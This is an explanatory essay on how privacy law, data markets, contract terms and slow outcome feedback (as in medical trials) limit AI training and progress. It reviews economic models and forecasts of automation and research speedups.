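HIPAA, a 1996 law, sets the main rules for medical records in the United States. It binds healthcare providers, insurers and the companies that handle records for them. A hospital can use identifiable records to treat patients and improve its own services, but it normally needs each patient's written authorisation, or a waiver from an ethics or privacy board, to give them to a developer for research. The hospital can de-identify records either by removing 18 kinds of identifier or by having an expert certify that the risk of identifying anyone is very small. HIPAA then no longer applies to those records, and the hospital can sell them.

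The 18 identifiers include any date more exact than a year, so removing them obscures the time between a treatment and its outcome. A prescription in 2024 and a stroke in 2025 could be a day apart or almost two years apart. The expert route can preserve more detail. A "limited data set" can too, because it keeps the dates but not the names, and a hospital can share it for research under a signed agreement. A software supplier that stores a hospital's records can de-identify them for its own purposes only if its contract with the hospital allows this. HIPAA generally doesn't cover what people type into a consumer chatbot, though other laws may.

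The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits the use of health data unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent or scientific research with legal safeguards. A newer regulation, the European Health Data Space, entered into force in March 2025 and should make access easier. From March 2029, companies and researchers will be able to apply to a national body for a permit to use most kinds of health record for purposes that include training AI systems. Patients will be able to opt out. Permit holders will have to work inside a secure computing system and can take away only anonymous results. It may be hard to show that a trained model is anonymous, because models can memorise parts of their training data.

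Since September 2025, the EU Data Act has let anyone who owns or rents a connected product, such as a tractor or an etching machine, obtain the data it generates in use and have that data sent to another company. A chip factory in Germany could, for example, have its etching machine's readings sent to an AI developer. The manufacturer can use the non-personal data only under a contract with the user.

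The right covers only raw and lightly processed readings, not what the manufacturer has inferred from them. The recipient can't use the readings to build a competing machine, and the manufacturer can sometimes withhold trade secrets. The largest platform companies, such as Alphabet and Microsoft, can't receive data under this right. The factory would still have to match the readings to its own yield results. The European Commission proposed amendments to the GDPR and the Data Act in November 2025.

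### Why useful data stay unsold

Many people can use the same data at once, a property economists call non-rivalry. If a second developer trains on a hospital's trial results, the first still has them. In *Nonrivalry and the Economics of Data* (2020), Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti argue that exclusive control therefore wastes value. In their model, firms that own data hoard it because selling it would help a newcomer replace them. If consumers owned the data instead, they would weigh the payment against their loss of privacy and sell to many firms, and the result would be close to the best possible. But the model assumes that each piece of data has a single owner, and several parties have a claim to a hospital record.

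Even when an owner is willing to sell data, a buyer can't judge them without examining them, and examining them allows the buyer to copy them. *The Economics of AI Training Data* (Oderinwale and Kazlauskas, 2025) calls this the "verification paradox."

Suppose half of all hospital datasets are worth $10 million to a developer, and the other half, which have poor follow-up, are worth $1 million. A developer that can't tell them apart will pay at most the average, $5.5 million. A hospital that would lose $7 million by sharing a good dataset refuses, even though the data are worth $10 million to the developer. Only poor datasets remain on sale, and the developer should then offer no more than $1 million.

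*A Sustainable AI Economy Needs Data Deals That Work for Generators* (Jia, Oala and colleagues, 2026) proposes testing data in a "sandbox", a restricted system in which a buyer trains small models on a sample to estimate how much the full dataset would help. This should work well for common events. But if treatment fails for 2% of patients, as in the second Kenyan trial, a sample of 1,000 patients contains only about 20 failures, too few for the buyer to learn much about the quality of the remaining data.

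The data deals that companies have disclosed offer little guidance on price. Jia and colleagues found 73 deals, mostly for news, images, academic writing and posts by internet users. Companies didn't disclose the price in 57 of them. OpenAI was the buyer in 24, and only six included a share of revenue for the people who produced the material. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas similarly found that the original creators were paid in seven of 24 major deals. The known prices are for content, such as $5,000 for a book, which doesn't help a hospital work out what ten years of follow-up are worth.

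### Could an AI developer outbid the firm?

Forethought argues that companies' reluctance to share data won't last once AI is far more capable and the gains from combining it with private data are much larger. A model trained on one company's data could then be useful across the economy, so the AI developer could pay the company more than the advantage of keeping its data private was worth and still profit. The developer could pay partly in its own shares, which would give the company a stake in the result.

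The outcome depends on how many firms hold similar records. Suppose each of five coating manufacturers has 20 years of records on how its products failed, and each would lose $10 million if its rivals could use a model trained on its records. A developer expects to earn $80 million from the model.

- If the developer needs all five sets of records, a deal could leave everyone better off, since the losses total only $50 million. But each manufacturer knows that it can block the model. If each holds out for $18 million, the total is $90 million and there is no deal.
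- If any one set is enough, each manufacturer knows that a rival's sale would destroy its advantage anyway. It might sell for $2 million to avoid getting nothing.

So if firms' records are interchangeable, the developer may be able to pay much less than Forethought suggests, but if every firm's records are essential, it may fail to buy them at all. The $80 million also includes only what the developer can charge. If competition between developers keeps prices low, most of the benefit goes to their customers, and the developer can't use that benefit to pay for data.

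Forethought puts more weight on a second arrangement, in which the developer trains a model on one company's data for that company alone. The company keeps its advantage, part of which is now in the model. Forethought concedes that this would be slower than pooling data. It could be much slower for noisy outcomes. If a drug comparison needs 3,200 patients per group, as in the earlier example, five hospitals that each enrol 640 per group a year could reach that number in one year together, but each would need five years alone.

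The Communications of the ACM column describes software suppliers that already charge customers more if they refuse to join a "customer learning network", in which the product learns from everyone's data. Other suppliers let the customer keep its data but claim ownership of whatever the model learns from it. Customers have been reluctant to sign such contracts because the distinction between the data and what the model learns from it is hard to enforce.

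Distrust could also undermine an exclusive arrangement. A company can't easily check whether lessons from its data have reached the developer's other models. Forethought accepts that employees may resist training their own replacements, but argues that once one firm in a competitive industry adopts AI, the others will soon have to follow. This argument supports using AI more than it supports sharing data, because a manufacturer could buy a model trained on its rivals' records and contribute none of its own. It is also weaker for public hospitals, which face less competition.

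### What "no training" clauses cover

AI developers' standard business contracts currently favour the customer. OpenAI's services agreement bars the company from using customers' content to improve its services unless they explicitly agree. Under Anthropic's commercial terms, quoted in *Does Anthropic train on your data?*, the company "may not train models on Customer Content from Services." Under Anthropic's *Privacy Policy*, the business customer is the "controller" of personal data that it puts into the commercial products, so the customer decides what happens to the data and Anthropic processes it on the customer's behalf.

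Feedback is an exception. If an employee rates a reply with a thumbs up or down, Anthropic can store the whole conversation for up to five years and may train on it after separating it from the user's identity. An administrator can turn this off. However, these ratings record quick judgements rather than outcomes.

Consumer terms are different and have changed. In June 2024, Anthropic said it didn't train on users' data without their explicit permission, in a passage quoted by the programmer and blogger Willison (2024). Since 25 September 2025, its consumer terms have allowed training on conversations unless the user opts out, according to Open Terms Archive's *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*. A scientist with a personal account can therefore have weaker protection than a colleague who uses the same model through an employer.

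Fish (2026), in *Alex Karp was right*, sees a gap in the business contracts too. OpenAI's clause protects the customer's input and the model's output. But newer models also write long reasoning before they answer, which can include facts from the customer's documents and new conclusions about its business. The contract doesn't make clear whether this reasoning counts as output. Fish compares the situation to a consultant who hands over a one-sentence answer and keeps the notebook. Fish runs a data-software company and offers no evidence that any developer trains on customers' reasoning, but a developer could remove the ambiguity by adding one sentence to the contract.

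Customers have another reason for caution when AI developers do their own research. R&D World reports that Anthropic paid roughly $400 million in stock for Coefficient Bio, a drug-research start-up, and plans its own drug discovery programme for neglected diseases. A drug company that uses Claude may wonder whether Anthropic will become a competitor, even though the programme targets diseases that drug companies usually avoid.

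### The dispute over an enzyme discovery

On 23 September 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude had discovered a new biological system in viruses that infect bacteria. The system includes a reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA. Anthropic's scientists gave Claude five examples of such enzymes and asked it to look for interesting new ones. About 950 agents searched for 21 hours and narrowed more than 200,000 enzymes to a shortlist of 20. One agent noticed an unusual series of repeated DNA sequences beside the gene for one enzyme. Anthropic calls the enzymes ARTs, and nobody yet knows what they do.

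Days later, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said his group had studied the same system for four years without publishing its findings. According to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times report, he had shared drafts of his dissertation and of a paper on the enzymes with Claude. He said his group had also identified the repeated sequences more than a year earlier, using the same 2022 experiment that Claude later analysed, and had shared this with Claude too.

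Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier publication describing the system, that it hadn't trained Claude on any user transcripts, and that its molecular biology team couldn't see them. According to NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?*, Anthropic accepts that earlier research had identified the enzyme and claims credit only for recognising the pattern beside it.

There is no public evidence that Mestre's work reached the model. Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* reports that he told CNN he couldn't show that it had and wasn't accusing Anthropic of taking the work deliberately. He now thinks it more likely that Anthropic's scientists gave the search more direction than the word "autonomous" suggests. Four of the six authors are senior molecular biologists or other experts in the field, according to a biologist who wasn't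 involved.

Some of the knowledge may also have been public. A company that Mestre once advised filed a patent in 2023 that covers some of these enzymes, and other researchers in the field had heard about them from his group. Two teams searching the same databases could easily find the same thing, though Mestre points out that the enzymes are rare and the repeats are hard to spot.

Outsiders can't settle the question because Anthropic holds most of the relevant records, including the training data, the exact prompts and the agents' logs. Mestre used a private account, and the consumer terms have allowed training on some conversations since 2025, but that isn't evidence that Anthropic trained on his. An independent reviewer could search the training data for his drafts and check what the scientists told the agents.

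Anthropic has already lost some data over the dispute. Mestre is ending his projects with Claude, and Ilya Finkelstein, a biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, expects many scientists to hesitate before entering unpublished results. Researchers may withhold their results if they can't verify a developer's promise, even if the developer is keeping it.

### Training without moving the data

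Federated training lets several companies improve a shared model without showing each other their records:

1. A coordinator sends every company a copy of the same model.
2. Each company trains its copy on its own records, inside its own systems.
3. Each sends back the changes to the model's parameters, but not the records.
4. The coordinator averages the changes, giving more weight to companies with more records.
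5. It sends out the updated model, and the cycle repeats.

The average change to a parameter is:

Δ = Σ (*n*ₖ ÷ *n*) Δₖ

Here *n*ₖ is the number of records at company *k*, *n* is the total, and Δₖ is the change that company *k* reports. If a company with 8,000 records raises a parameter by 0.10 and one with 2,000 lowers it by 0.05, the shared model's parameter rises by 0.07.

Between 2019 and 2022, ten large drug companies jointly trained a model on their private data in a European project called MELLODDY. The data included more than 2.6 billion measurements of over 21 million molecules. The companies shared the main body of the model, but each kept private the last part, which made predictions for its own assays. Predictions improved only modestly, with larger gains for safety and for how the body handles a drug. Adding more data helped less and less. These large companies already had a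 lot of data, so smaller ones might gain more.

In September 2025, Eli Lilly launched TuneLab, which gives smaller biotechnology companies free access to models trained on Lilly's past experiments, including failures. Lilly says the data cost more than $1 billion to produce. In return for access, the companies contribute training data through a federated system run by an outside firm, so neither side sees the other's records. The exchange avoids having to price data that nobody can inspect, because the companies can test whether the models help. Sharing with small companies is also less risky for Lilly because they are more often its partners than its direct rivals.

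In federated training, the model updates that a company sends can reveal something about its records, and projects often encrypt them so that the coordinator sees only their total. A company can also contribute mislabelled results that nobody else can inspect. The basic method doesn't link records held in different places. If one hospital holds a patient's prescription and another holds the record of her stroke, neither hospital's training can connect the two unless the hospitals first match her records.

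An owner can instead let an AI system query the data where they are stored. The genetics company Helix has connected its collection of more than 500,000 linked genetic and clinical records to Claude Science, Anthropic's research tool, according to Anthropic's *Claude Science (beta)*. This lets researchers query the records without Helix handing over the whole collection.

### Research access to health data

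Mullainathan and Obermeyer blame the slow progress of medical AI mainly on poor access to data, rather than on money, regulation or doctors' attitudes. They argue that a tool like their heart-attack model would appeal to hospitals under either of the main American payment systems. A hospital paid for each procedure could profit by testing more high-risk patients, and one paid a fixed sum per patient could save by testing fewer low-risk ones. The FDA has approved hundreds of AI devices, and doctors in Mullainathan and Obermeyer's own project were keen to use a tool once they had seen evidence that it worked.

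Getting the data was harder. Both researchers worked at the same university, but only one could see the records, because an affiliated hospital also employed him. Any analyst they wanted to add had to become a hospital employee. The researchers accept that privacy matters but think that de-identification and secure computing can largely protect it. They see the main obstacle as each hospital having little to gain from providing open data, even though everyone would benefit from it.

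They have helped set up two platforms in response. Nightingale Open Science, a non-profit, gives researchers free-standing datasets that link medical images to what later happened to the patients. It focuses on images because they contain information that doctors miss, whereas written notes mostly record what doctors already noticed. Its partners include a wealthy teaching hospital and a poorer county hospital in the San Francisco area, and the largest hospital in Taiwan.

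Dandelion Health, a company in which both hold large stakes, leases product developers access to de-identified records from several American hospital groups. The hospitals keep ownership of the data and review every request, and Dandelion never sells the data. Customers can test a product on the records before deciding whether to develop it. But such a platform can't provide results for tests that doctors never ordered.

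### Kasy's case for democratic control

Better access to data leaves open the question of what the data should be used for. In *The Means of Prediction and the Production Function of AI*, the economist Maximilian Kasy (2026) argues that those who control the inputs to AI systems (data, computing power, expertise and energy) choose the systems' goals. He concludes that the people affected by a system should share in choosing its goal.

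Individual rights over data, such as those in the GDPR, can't achieve this, in Kasy's view, because a model learns patterns that also apply to people who contributed nothing. His example is a health insurer that asks people to share their medical records. It promises differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee that its results will be almost the same whether or not any one person takes part:

*P*(result with your record) ≤ *e*^ε × *P*(result without it)

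If ε is 0.1, one person's record can raise the probability of any result by at most about 10.5%. Sharing is then nearly harmless to each individual, so many people accept a small payment for their data. The insurer learns to predict a disease from public information and refuses to cover anyone likely to have it, including people who never shared anything. Economists call this harm to others a data externality. Jones and Tonetti's proposal has the same problem, because consumers who sell their own data have no reason to consider that harm.

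Kasy suggests that a randomly selected panel of affected people, like a jury, could meet regularly, hear evidence and decide what a system should aim for. He also suggests letting everyone vote on such questions or pass their vote to someone they trust. He doesn't work out who would count as affected or how a panel could bind a company in another country. Patients may also want different things. Someone with a rare disease might accept more risk to her privacy for a faster cure than a healthy person would.

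Legislators can also restrict a harmful use without deciding who controls the data. The European Health Data Space will prohibit companies from using data obtained through its permits as a basis for denying a person or group insurance or raising their premiums. That would stop Kasy's insurer from using such data for this purpose, but not from buying a similar prediction built on other data.

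## How far slow outcomes hold back AI progress

The statement that slow outcomes hold back AI can mean three different things. In the case of a hospital that wants to prevent strokes, they are:

- Slow outcomes delay better models. AI developers can't improve their next general-purpose model much until results like the hospital's come in.
- Slow outcomes delay automation. The next model is better at most things, but it can't take over the doctor's job of choosing drugs.
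- Slow outcomes delay benefits. A model has already found a better drug, but patients have to wait years for the trials.

Any one of these can be true without the others. For example, a ten-year drug trial is strong evidence that patients will have to wait for benefits, but it gives little reason to expect the next AI model to be delayed.

### Better models without slow outcomes

AI research mostly happens on computers, so researchers seldom have to wait for results from patients or harvests. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (DeBardeleben, 2026) cites OpenAI's own figures, which show that by mid-August 2026 the company's research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour workdays of AI agents for every human workday. Those figures are preliminary, and more activity doesn't necessarily mean more progress.

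Forethought expects this to lead to a "software intelligence explosion", in which AI systems take over AI research and rapidly improve their successors inside data centres. Forecasts of such an explosion extrapolate a trend in which AI systems need less computing and less data to reach the same performance, so the forecasts don't depend on a growing supply of data. Forethought still expects data problems to slow the process. For example, today's models understand current techniques partly because people have written millions of tutorials and programs that use them, and a technique invented by an AI would have no such material. But Forethought would be surprised if such problems made the explosion take more than twice as long.

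It makes less confident claims about the previous step, automating AI research. Developers have plenty of computer code to train on but few records of skills such as choosing promising research questions. It can also take months or years to find out whether a line of research was worth pursuing. So slow outcomes could delay better models, but the delay would come mainly from the slow parts of AI research itself and much less from waiting for hospitals' results.

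### Would a better learner need the outside world?

Forethought also predicts that the explosion would produce learning methods at least as sample-efficient as people. It notes that human learning evolved for hunting on the savannah but also works for string theory. AI developers could aim for this kind of transfer deliberately by developing a method on coding and mathematics, testing it on unfamiliar digital tasks such as specialised accounting software, and then trying it on a few real jobs.

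The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect slower progress. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that a game-playing program can learn from millions of simulated games, but systems for most real uses have to learn from experience in the world, where mistakes can have serious consequences. They give the example of self-driving cars, where developers needed more driving data to improve safety but couldn't put many cars on the road until they were safer. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect people and organisations to take a long time to change how they work. Their argument is mainly about automation and AI's benefits, and it doesn't rule out rapid progress on tasks that developers can run entirely on computers.

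In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) replies more directly to the idea of an explosion inside data centres. He argues that the necessary data don't exist yet for most jobs, and that better sample efficiency doesn't help without samples. Much of what people have written about a job describes it without recording how anyone did it. Reed compares training on such writing to training a chess program on commentary instead of games. In his view, simulation doesn't solve the problem, because some information comes into existence only when people act. For example, nobody knows whether customers will buy a new product until it goes on sale.

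He also doubts that AI systems in a data centre could tell whether they were getting better at such jobs. He notes that even in programming, human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on SWE-Bench, a test based on real software projects.

Reed warns readers that his essay makes "bombastic claims", and some of his evidence is informal. But his main point is compatible with much of Forethought's argument, because Forethought also expects AI systems to need real-world data before they can do most jobs. They disagree about how long it takes to get the data. A learner that needs 20 attempts at a task could be competent within a month if each attempt takes a day to show a result, but it would need a century if each takes five years and has to build on the last.

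### A thousand people for four months

Forethought estimates that if 1,000 people in each job recorded their screens and wore head cameras, AI would have about 300 years of experience of that job within four months (1,000 people times four months is 333 years). To learn a skill that only one person has, AI would have to shadow that person like an apprentice.

These recordings would be demonstration data. How many of them would also be outcome data depends on the feedback delay. If people made decisions at a steady rate over 120 days, the share with a known result on the last day would be:

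| Feedback delay | Decisions with a known result |
|---|---|
| 8 days | 93% |
| 30 days | 75% |
| 90 days | 25% |
| 1 year | None |
| 5 years | None |

Recording a million people instead of a thousand would give a thousand times as many demonstrations, but wouldn't change the last two rows. Even a very sample-efficient learner would have to wait for its first five-year result. Old records can supply such results for treatments that doctors already use, but not for new ones.

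However, a model may not need new outcome data to take over a job. An experienced doctor's habits reflect past trials and what happened to earlier patients, and a model that copied her well would inherit some of that knowledge. Newly qualified doctors also start work with much of their knowledge inherited from others, and they don't wait five years to see how their first patients do. Lawyers give advice throughout their careers without learning what different advice would have achieved. So slow outcomes are less of an obstacle to matching people at a job than to surpassing them or proving that a system has surpassed them.

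This makes Forethought's forecast for automation less vulnerable than the table suggests. Forethought guesses that in competitive industries AI will learn to do most work within a year of the explosion. The forecast still depends on an explosion that hasn't happened and on firms agreeing to share their records.

### When data come free with production

Instead of organising a special recording effort, firms could let data build up as they work. In *Data-Driven Automation*, the MIT economists Maryam Farboodi, Andrew Koh and Anchi Xia model a whole economy that learns in this way. Each task needs its own data, and the productivity of machines at task *i* is:

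productivity = *f*ᵢ × *D*ᵢ^η

Here *D*ᵢ is the amount of data on the task and *f*ᵢ is how useful those data are. The number η, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly extra data lose their value. At η = 0.2, the setting in the paper's simulations, doubling the data raises productivity by 15%. Each unit of a task that a person or machine completes adds one unit of data. Firms switch a task to machines when that becomes cheaper than paying people.

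Whether machines eventually take over everything depends on σ, which measures how easily the economy can substitute one task for another:

- If σ is at most 1/η, people's share of tasks eventually falls towards zero. A hospital can't make up for a shortage of surgery by taking more X-rays, so it keeps operating, and each operation adds to the data on surgery.
- If σ is greater than 1/η, and tasks differ enough in how much they gain from data, people keep some tasks permanently. The economy does more and more of what machines already do well, so data on the other tasks fall ever further behind.

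Even when automation eventually becomes complete, the last part is slow. If the amount of capital is fixed, the share of tasks that people perform falls as a power law:

people's share of tasks ∝ *t*^(−η/(1 − η))

With η = 0.2, the exponent is −0.25, so the share of tasks people do halves each time the number of years grows 16-fold. If people still did 5% of tasks in year 10, they would do 2.5% in year 160. With η = 0.5, they would reach 2.5% in year 20. Machines could do these last tasks, but people keep them because their labor is cheaper.

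The paper's case for slow automation is weaker than it first appears. In one of its simulations, the slowdown begins only after machines have taken over about 95% of tasks. If data from one task also help with others, and these links connect all tasks directly or indirectly, automation becomes complete whatever the value of σ. If capital can grow, the model produces explosive growth.

The model also leaves out most of what makes outcome data difficult to collect. In the model, data arrive immediately and cost nothing beyond the work itself. A hospital gets a record of each prescription for free, but finding out whether a different drug would have been better can take a trial that costs more than $100,000 per patient. The economists acknowledge that developers now pay experts to produce data for tasks that AI can't yet do, and suggest that this may be only a "cold start" problem.

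A delay would be fairly easy to add to the model. If every result arrived a year late, automation would start later, but the long-run pattern would probably be the same. Outcomes that nobody ever records are a more serious problem, because they would make *f*ᵢ zero for learning from results, and the model requires *f*ᵢ to be positive for every task.

The paper finds that when tasks are hard to substitute, firms initially use machines too little on tasks that lack data, because they ignore how much the data would help everyone later. This gives some theoretical support to large data-collection programmes like the one DePue proposes.

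### How hard it is to check the work

Other economists ask whether anyone can tell good work from bad. Daron Acemoglu, in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), separates easy tasks from hard ones. An easy task, such as boiling an egg, has a clear measure of success and a simple link between action and result. In a hard task, such as finding the cause of a persistent cough, the right action depends on many details, and there may be no clear measure of success to learn from. He expects AI to learn hard tasks mostly by copying people, which would limit how far it could surpass them.

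Acemoglu estimated that AI would raise total productivity by at most 0.66% over ten years, or less than 0.53% after allowing for hard tasks. Hard tasks therefore account for only a small part of his pessimism, which comes mostly from his assumptions about how many tasks AI would take over and how much money it would save on each. According to Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Aghion and Bunel made different assumptions and got an increase of 0.7 percentage points per year, about ten times his estimate.

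Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, put the feedback delay directly into the cost of checking a task:

cost to check = expert's wage × feedback delay ÷ expert's experience

The delay runs from milliseconds for a programming error to years for an investment in a start-up. Experience lowers the cost because an expert can often judge how something will turn out before it does. But experts also charge more, and if their pay rises faster than their speed, checking becomes more expensive. Comparing this cost with the cost of automating the task gives four categories (the examples are illustrative):

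| | Affordable to check | Too expensive to check |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap to automate | "Safe industrial zone": code with good tests | "Runaway risk zone": long-term investment advice |
| Expensive to automate | "Human artisan zone": repairing a leaking roof | "Pure tacit zone": mentoring a new manager |

Catalini and colleagues think that AI succeeded early in chat, images and short pieces of code because people can check the results quickly. But they expect companies to also use AI on work that nobody can afford to check, which may be profitable because others bear much of the cost of the mistakes. In that case slow outcomes would delay the discovery that the automated work was bad, but not the automation itself. The problem could also get worse, because people learn to check work by doing it as juniors, and AI may take over the junior jobs.

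However, the formula exaggerates the cost of a long delay. It multiplies the expert's wage by the whole wait, on the grounds that the expert is responsible for the result until it arrives. That makes sense for an investor whose money is at risk, but a nurse who measures a patient's blood pressure after a year doesn't spend the whole year working on that result. In the clinic budget worked out earlier, calling patients after a year instead of eight days multiplied the delay by 46 but raised the cost per result by only about half. Waiting often costs little, and its greater drawback is that it leaves fewer chances to adapt.

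### How much faster medical research could go

The case that slow outcomes delay benefits is strongest in medicine. Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues (2025), in *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?*, estimated how much AI could speed up a research project. They divided research into nine tasks, from reading the literature to publishing the results, and collected 20 estimates of acceleration from 16 publications. These fell into two groups, which the researchers turned into two scenarios. With current AI, all work goes about twice as fast. With far more advanced AI, mental work goes 100 times as fast and laboratory work 25 times. They then applied a simple formula:

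total time = (time that AI can shorten ÷ acceleration) + time that nothing can shorten

Their example is a three-year project with three months of unavoidable waiting for biological processes, such as cell growth. The last row below changes the example by replacing all the laboratory work with a one-year follow-up of patients.

| Scenario | Mental work | Laboratory work | Unavoidable waiting | Total |
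|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 24 months | 9 months | 3 months | 36 months |
| Current AI | 12 | 4.5 | 3 | 19.5 |
| Advanced AI | 0.24 | 0.36 | 3 | 3.6 |
| Advanced AI, one-year follow-up | 0.24 | None | 12 | 12.2 |

The advanced AI makes the original project ten times as fast, but the project with a one-year follow-up only three times as fast. With a five-year follow-up, the total time would fall from 84 months to just over 60. The headline result therefore depends largely on the three-month wait, which the researchers assumed for their example.

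The published speedups are also uneven evidence, because many are for a single step under good conditions. One system wrote encyclopedia-style articles in eight minutes, compared with the 10–40 hours that human editors report. Whole projects have sped up less. A protein-engineering project took six months, including shipping delays, compared with the usual 6–12 months. Its developers thought one to two weeks might be possible with continuous operation.

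Hebenstreit and colleagues also surveyed eight senior biomedical researchers about projects they had led. The projects had taken six years on average, and 73% of that time was spent on mental work. Nearly all the researchers thought the advanced scenario overestimated how much AI could speed up generating hypotheses and designing and carrying out experiments. They found large speedups more plausible in ethics approval and in writing up results. One said that taking blood from 200 people takes a certain amount of time. Eight people are too few to represent the field, and experts can be wrong about technology that doesn't exist yet, but their doubts about speeding up experiments fit the formula.

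Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* quotes Dario Amodei's forecast that powerful AI could compress 50–100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5–10 years. Only one or two successive rounds of five-year follow-up fit in that period. The forecast could still be right if most of the progress came from running many projects at once, or from treatments that show their effects quickly. It seems unlikely to be right for drugs that prevent slow diseases, unless researchers find good proxies for the long-term outcomes.

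### What stays scarce

DeBardeleben, of Los Alamos National Laboratory, argues that if AI did nearly all computer-based research better and more cheaply than people, the limits on science would be choosing worthwhile questions, getting access to the physical world, establishing which claims the evidence supports, and having institutions that can take responsibility for decisions. Ding similarly expects evaluation and physical experiments to become the main bottleneck.

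DeBardeleben gives the example of a search for a material that can survive an extreme environment. AI agents propose 10,000 compositions, and simulations narrow them to 40. The programme chooses six to make, but there is only enough instrument time to measure two. If the agents were ten times faster, they would propose 100,000 compositions, but the programme could still measure only two.

DeBardeleben accepts that more capable AI would also be better at choosing experiments and analysing evidence, but argues that reasoning can't supply a measurement that nobody has made. He may underestimate the benefit of choosing experiments better, since two well-chosen measurements can be more informative than 50 poor ones. His employer also runs the kind of facilities that would become more valuable if he is right. Still, his argument holds whenever the existing evidence fits more than one answer.

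Jones and Tonetti model how such bottlenecks could affect the whole economy. They assume that every task is essential and none can fully replace another, so the slowest-improving tasks, or "weak links", limit total output. In their simulation, automation raises output only 4% above steady growth by 2040 and 19% by 2060. The paper is very preliminary, and they used ChatGPT to estimate how many tasks machines had taken over in the past. Inference Magazine also allows for bottlenecks but expects AI to add 3–9% a year to growth, probably near the lower end.

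Slow outcomes don't cause all of the delay in benefits. The first commercial power station opened in 1882, but electricity didn't overtake steam as American industry's main source of power until 1920, although anyone could see at once whether an electric motor worked. All eight biomedical researchers said that the time the scientific community needs to absorb new tools would limit progress at least moderately. Mathematics now has the same problem, even though its results are quick to check. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts from an unreleased model, and DeBardeleben notes that reviewing, correcting and absorbing them is now the bottleneck.

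### Fast and slow fields compared

If slow outcomes hold back AI progress, AI should have made more measurable progress where results arrive quickly. Mathematics is the most striking example. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of very hard problems with answers that a program can check. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that the best score was about 5% at the set's launch in July 2025, and that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026. The two scores aren't strictly comparable, because the first was on the original 50 problems and the second on a corrected set of 43.

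DeBardeleben gives another example, the search for the largest network in which each point has a limited number of connections and any two points are within a set number of steps of each other. A public table lists the records for 126 versions of this problem. Between January and 7 October 2026, people added 192 new records across 80 of them. He cautions that the table's history is incomplete and that the timing doesn't prove AI was the cause.

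| Field | Time to a result | Measured change |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Seconds | Best score rose from about 5% to 97.6% in 14 months |
| Making proteins without cells | About a day | Cost per gram 40% below an earlier recipe's, after six months |
| Primary care in Nairobi | 8–14 days | Fewer treatment errors, no clear change in recovery |
| Breast screening in Sweden | About two years | Slightly fewer cancers between screenings, possibly by chance |
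| AI-designed drugs in Phase II | About three years | Success rate similar to other drugs' |

The pattern fits the idea that slow outcomes hold AI back but can't prove it, partly because the rows measure different things. A test score can rise from 5% to 97.6% in a year, but no tool could raise a recovery rate that much when almost all patients already recover. Mathematics also has other advantages, such as agreed answers, a large written record of the work itself and heavy investment from AI developers.

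Results in the slow fields also come from older systems. The breast-screening trial tested software that was already in use in 2021, and its main result came out in 2026. Even if today's models were much better than doctors at preventing strokes, there would be no five-year results to show it. Some of the gap between fast and slow fields may therefore exist because people have not had time to measure newer systems in the slow fields.

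AI does not always make more progress where outcomes are quick to measure. AlphaFold succeeded even though protein structures are slow to determine. The results of the algorithm that tuned a chip-cutting laser were quick to check, but it saved no time.

Comparisons within one field are more informative because fewer of these differences affect them. AI-designed drugs have done better than others in Phase I but not in Phase II. The newer version of the Swedish trial's software flagged more of the cancers that radiologists find at screening, but no more of those that appear later. Both results fit the idea that AI improves most where feedback is quick, but the later outcomes are also harder to predict, which could also explain the results. For instance, many of the cancers that appear between screenings were not visible on the earlier mammogram or had not yet developed.

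A developer could measure part of the effect of slow outcomes by training several copies of a model on the same programming tasks, with the same total number of scored attempts, and varying only the number of rounds the attempts are divided into. One copy might get 1,000 small rounds and another ten large ones. The difference in their final scores would show how much a learner loses when it has few chances to adapt, as in a hospital where each round takes a year.
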